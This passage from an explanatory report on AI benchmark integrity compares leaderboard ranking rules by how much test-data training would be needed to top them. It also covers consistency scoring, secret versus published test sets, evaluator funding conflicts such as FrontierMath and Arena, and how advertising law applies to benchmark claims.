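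The researchers also tested two other rules. One ranks models by their median task score. The other, pairwise majority, puts a model first if it equals or beats each rival on at least half the tasks. They applied all four rules to real results from 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would have to train on.

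| Ranking rule | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Models already near the top are more of a concern than typical ones, because they need far less help to reach first place and a mediocre model that suddenly came first would attract suspicion. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could lead the average-score ranking by training on five subjects or fewer, including the existing leader, which needs no training. Under the mean win rate, only one model (5%) could, and it must be the leader itself. So two challengers could have taken first place with this little training under the average score, but none could have under the mean win rate. These counts are rough because there are only 22 models.

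The study also proves that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little practical protection, because the researchers solved the real cases exactly with standard software, and a developer could do the same.

The table assumes that a model trained on a task always scores 100% on it and gets no worse at anything else, which favours developers who cheat. Real leaks help less. Soofi S, for example, failed more than half of the GPQA Diamond questions despite training on reworded versions of them. A real developer would therefore probably need to train on more tasks than the table suggests. The comparison between the rules is more reliable than the task counts.

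Under the mean win rate, a model's rank depends on which other models are present, so adding or removing weak ones can reorder the leaders. Stanford's HELM project originally used this measure, but its HELM Capabilities leaderboard adopted average scores in 2025, partly for this reason. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is also an average. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of it, so a model that gained 20 points on that benchmark alone would rise by 3 points overall.

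Another way to make manipulation harder is to rank models by what people use. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy proposed using OpenRouter's traffic figures. OpenRouter's customers pay to use models for real work, so they have good reason to choose carefully. Willison liked the idea but pointed out that a single large customer could change the ranking by switching models. Price also affects usage. A free version of a DeepSeek model was among the five most used models that month, which is evidence of its value for money but not that it was better than the paid models below it. OpenRouter publishes such a ranking, and it is a useful check on the others if readers don't treat it as a measure of ability alone.

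### Getting it right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds, and some count a task as solved if any of several tries works. A stricter method counts a task only if every try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k do is

p^k

A benchmark can measure how often a model succeeds on every one of several tries at the same task. Tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, introduced such a measure in 2024. A model that succeeds on 90% of tries would pass eight in a row only 43% of the time. The measure removes the advantage of reporting the best of several tries, and customers can use it to judge how far they can rely on the model without checking its work.

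A consistency score can distinguish between models that score equally well on an ordinary test. Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 3% and passes the rest, so its score stays at 97% over any number of repeats. The second has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, so it would answer only about 78% of the questions correctly eight times in a row.

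A customer could learn which questions the first model fails and give those to a person instead, but the second model's errors could occur on any question. Testers can also reword each question between tries, which would show whether a model's success depends on a particular wording.

Consistency scores depend on the number of tries and on how much the wording changes, so two tests that differ in either can't be compared directly. The method also requires running each task repeatedly, which is a serious obstacle for agent benchmarks on which a single try can take hours. But developers already repeat many of those tests to get a steadier average, so they could report the share of tasks the model completed every time without running more tests.

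### Secrecy and openness

Keeping benchmark questions secret prevents leaks, but it also makes faulty questions harder for others to find. Because OpenAI could read the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, it was able to discover that about 30% of them were broken. If the benchmark's makers had kept those tasks secret, the faults would still have lowered every score, or favoured models that guessed the hidden requirements, and nobody else would have known. Similarly, the contamination in Soofi S was discovered because its training data was open.

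Arena combines the two. It publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, and states in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard". Outsiders can audit the arithmetic but not the private testing, which Singh and colleagues had to study using battles they collected themselves.

The best compromise is probably to keep a set of questions secret while it is in use, so that developers can't train on it, and publish it once the operator replaces it. Outsiders can then look for broken tasks, rerun the models that are still available and correct the old scores. Until publication, independent reviewers could inspect the questions confidentially and report what share they found faulty. The operator has to keep writing new questions, but it would have to do that anyway once models had mastered the old ones.

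When a test is secret and no outsider reviews it, the public has to trust whoever keeps it, so the keeper's income and agreements matter more than they would for an open test.

### Who pays the evaluator

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's result on it. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

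There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But its competitors did not have the same access, and a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model. Epoch AI responded by describing the arrangement publicly and setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. For the harder Tier 4, it withheld both the problems and the solutions for 20 items.

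Withholding part of a test allows a simple check. If a company's model does much better on the problems whose answers the company has, something is wrong. With 50 problems in one group and 250 in the other, though, the check is weak. For a model that solves 40% of both, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 250) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 points. An unfair advantage of less than about 15 points could pass for chance.

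Arena has a different conflict of interest, because it earns money from companies it ranks. LMArena's *New Product* announced the paid service in September 2025 and named "model labs" among its intended customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company also supplies AI developers with research data, such as data on how people get around a model's safeguards. Its annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, as Constantin noted, so a dissatisfied one can stop paying quickly.

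TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* asked how Arena could be neutral when the companies it ranks "are also their backers". According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, the named investors in its October funding round were mostly venture capital firms, along with the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell, and none was a leading AI laboratory. Any influence the laboratories have on Arena is therefore more likely to come from their role as customers than as investors.

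Nobody has produced evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank. Arena also has a strong reason to protect its ranking, since few companies would pay for evaluations from a site they believed to be corrupt. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules, which reasonable people can disagree about. For example, Arena still allows unlimited private testing, which suits large laboratories. But LMArena was already defending the practice in spring 2025, months before it had a paid service, so its income can't be the original reason.

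Arena could reduce the doubt by publishing the share of its income that comes from ranked companies and by letting an outside auditor examine the private tests. Complete independence is harder to arrange, because running the leading models on long tasks is expensive and the organisations most willing to pay are those that sell models or have invested in them. Governments and foundations could pay instead, but the public would then depend on their continued interest.

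### False claims and the law

Advertising law already covers benchmark claims. The US Federal Trade Commission considers an advertisement deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. An advertisement that reports a true score can therefore break the law if it omits something important, such as the fact that the tested model is not for sale.

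The commission has enforced these rules against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the commission alleged that independent tests had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, and Workado accepted an order not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, the company must explain what any such figure in its marketing means and how it was calculated, which is close to what Ganhotra and others want for benchmark scores.

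Both cases concerned a specialised product and a measure of its accuracy. There is no well-known case of a court or regulator penalising a developer over a leaderboard rank or a general-purpose model's benchmark score. Such a case would be harder to win. A regulator would have to show that customers relied on the score, and the company could reply that it disclosed the harness in a footnote, that its rivals did the same, or that there was no agreed way to run the test. Common reporting standards would weaken those defences, because a company that silently departed from them would find it harder to call its result an ordinary score.
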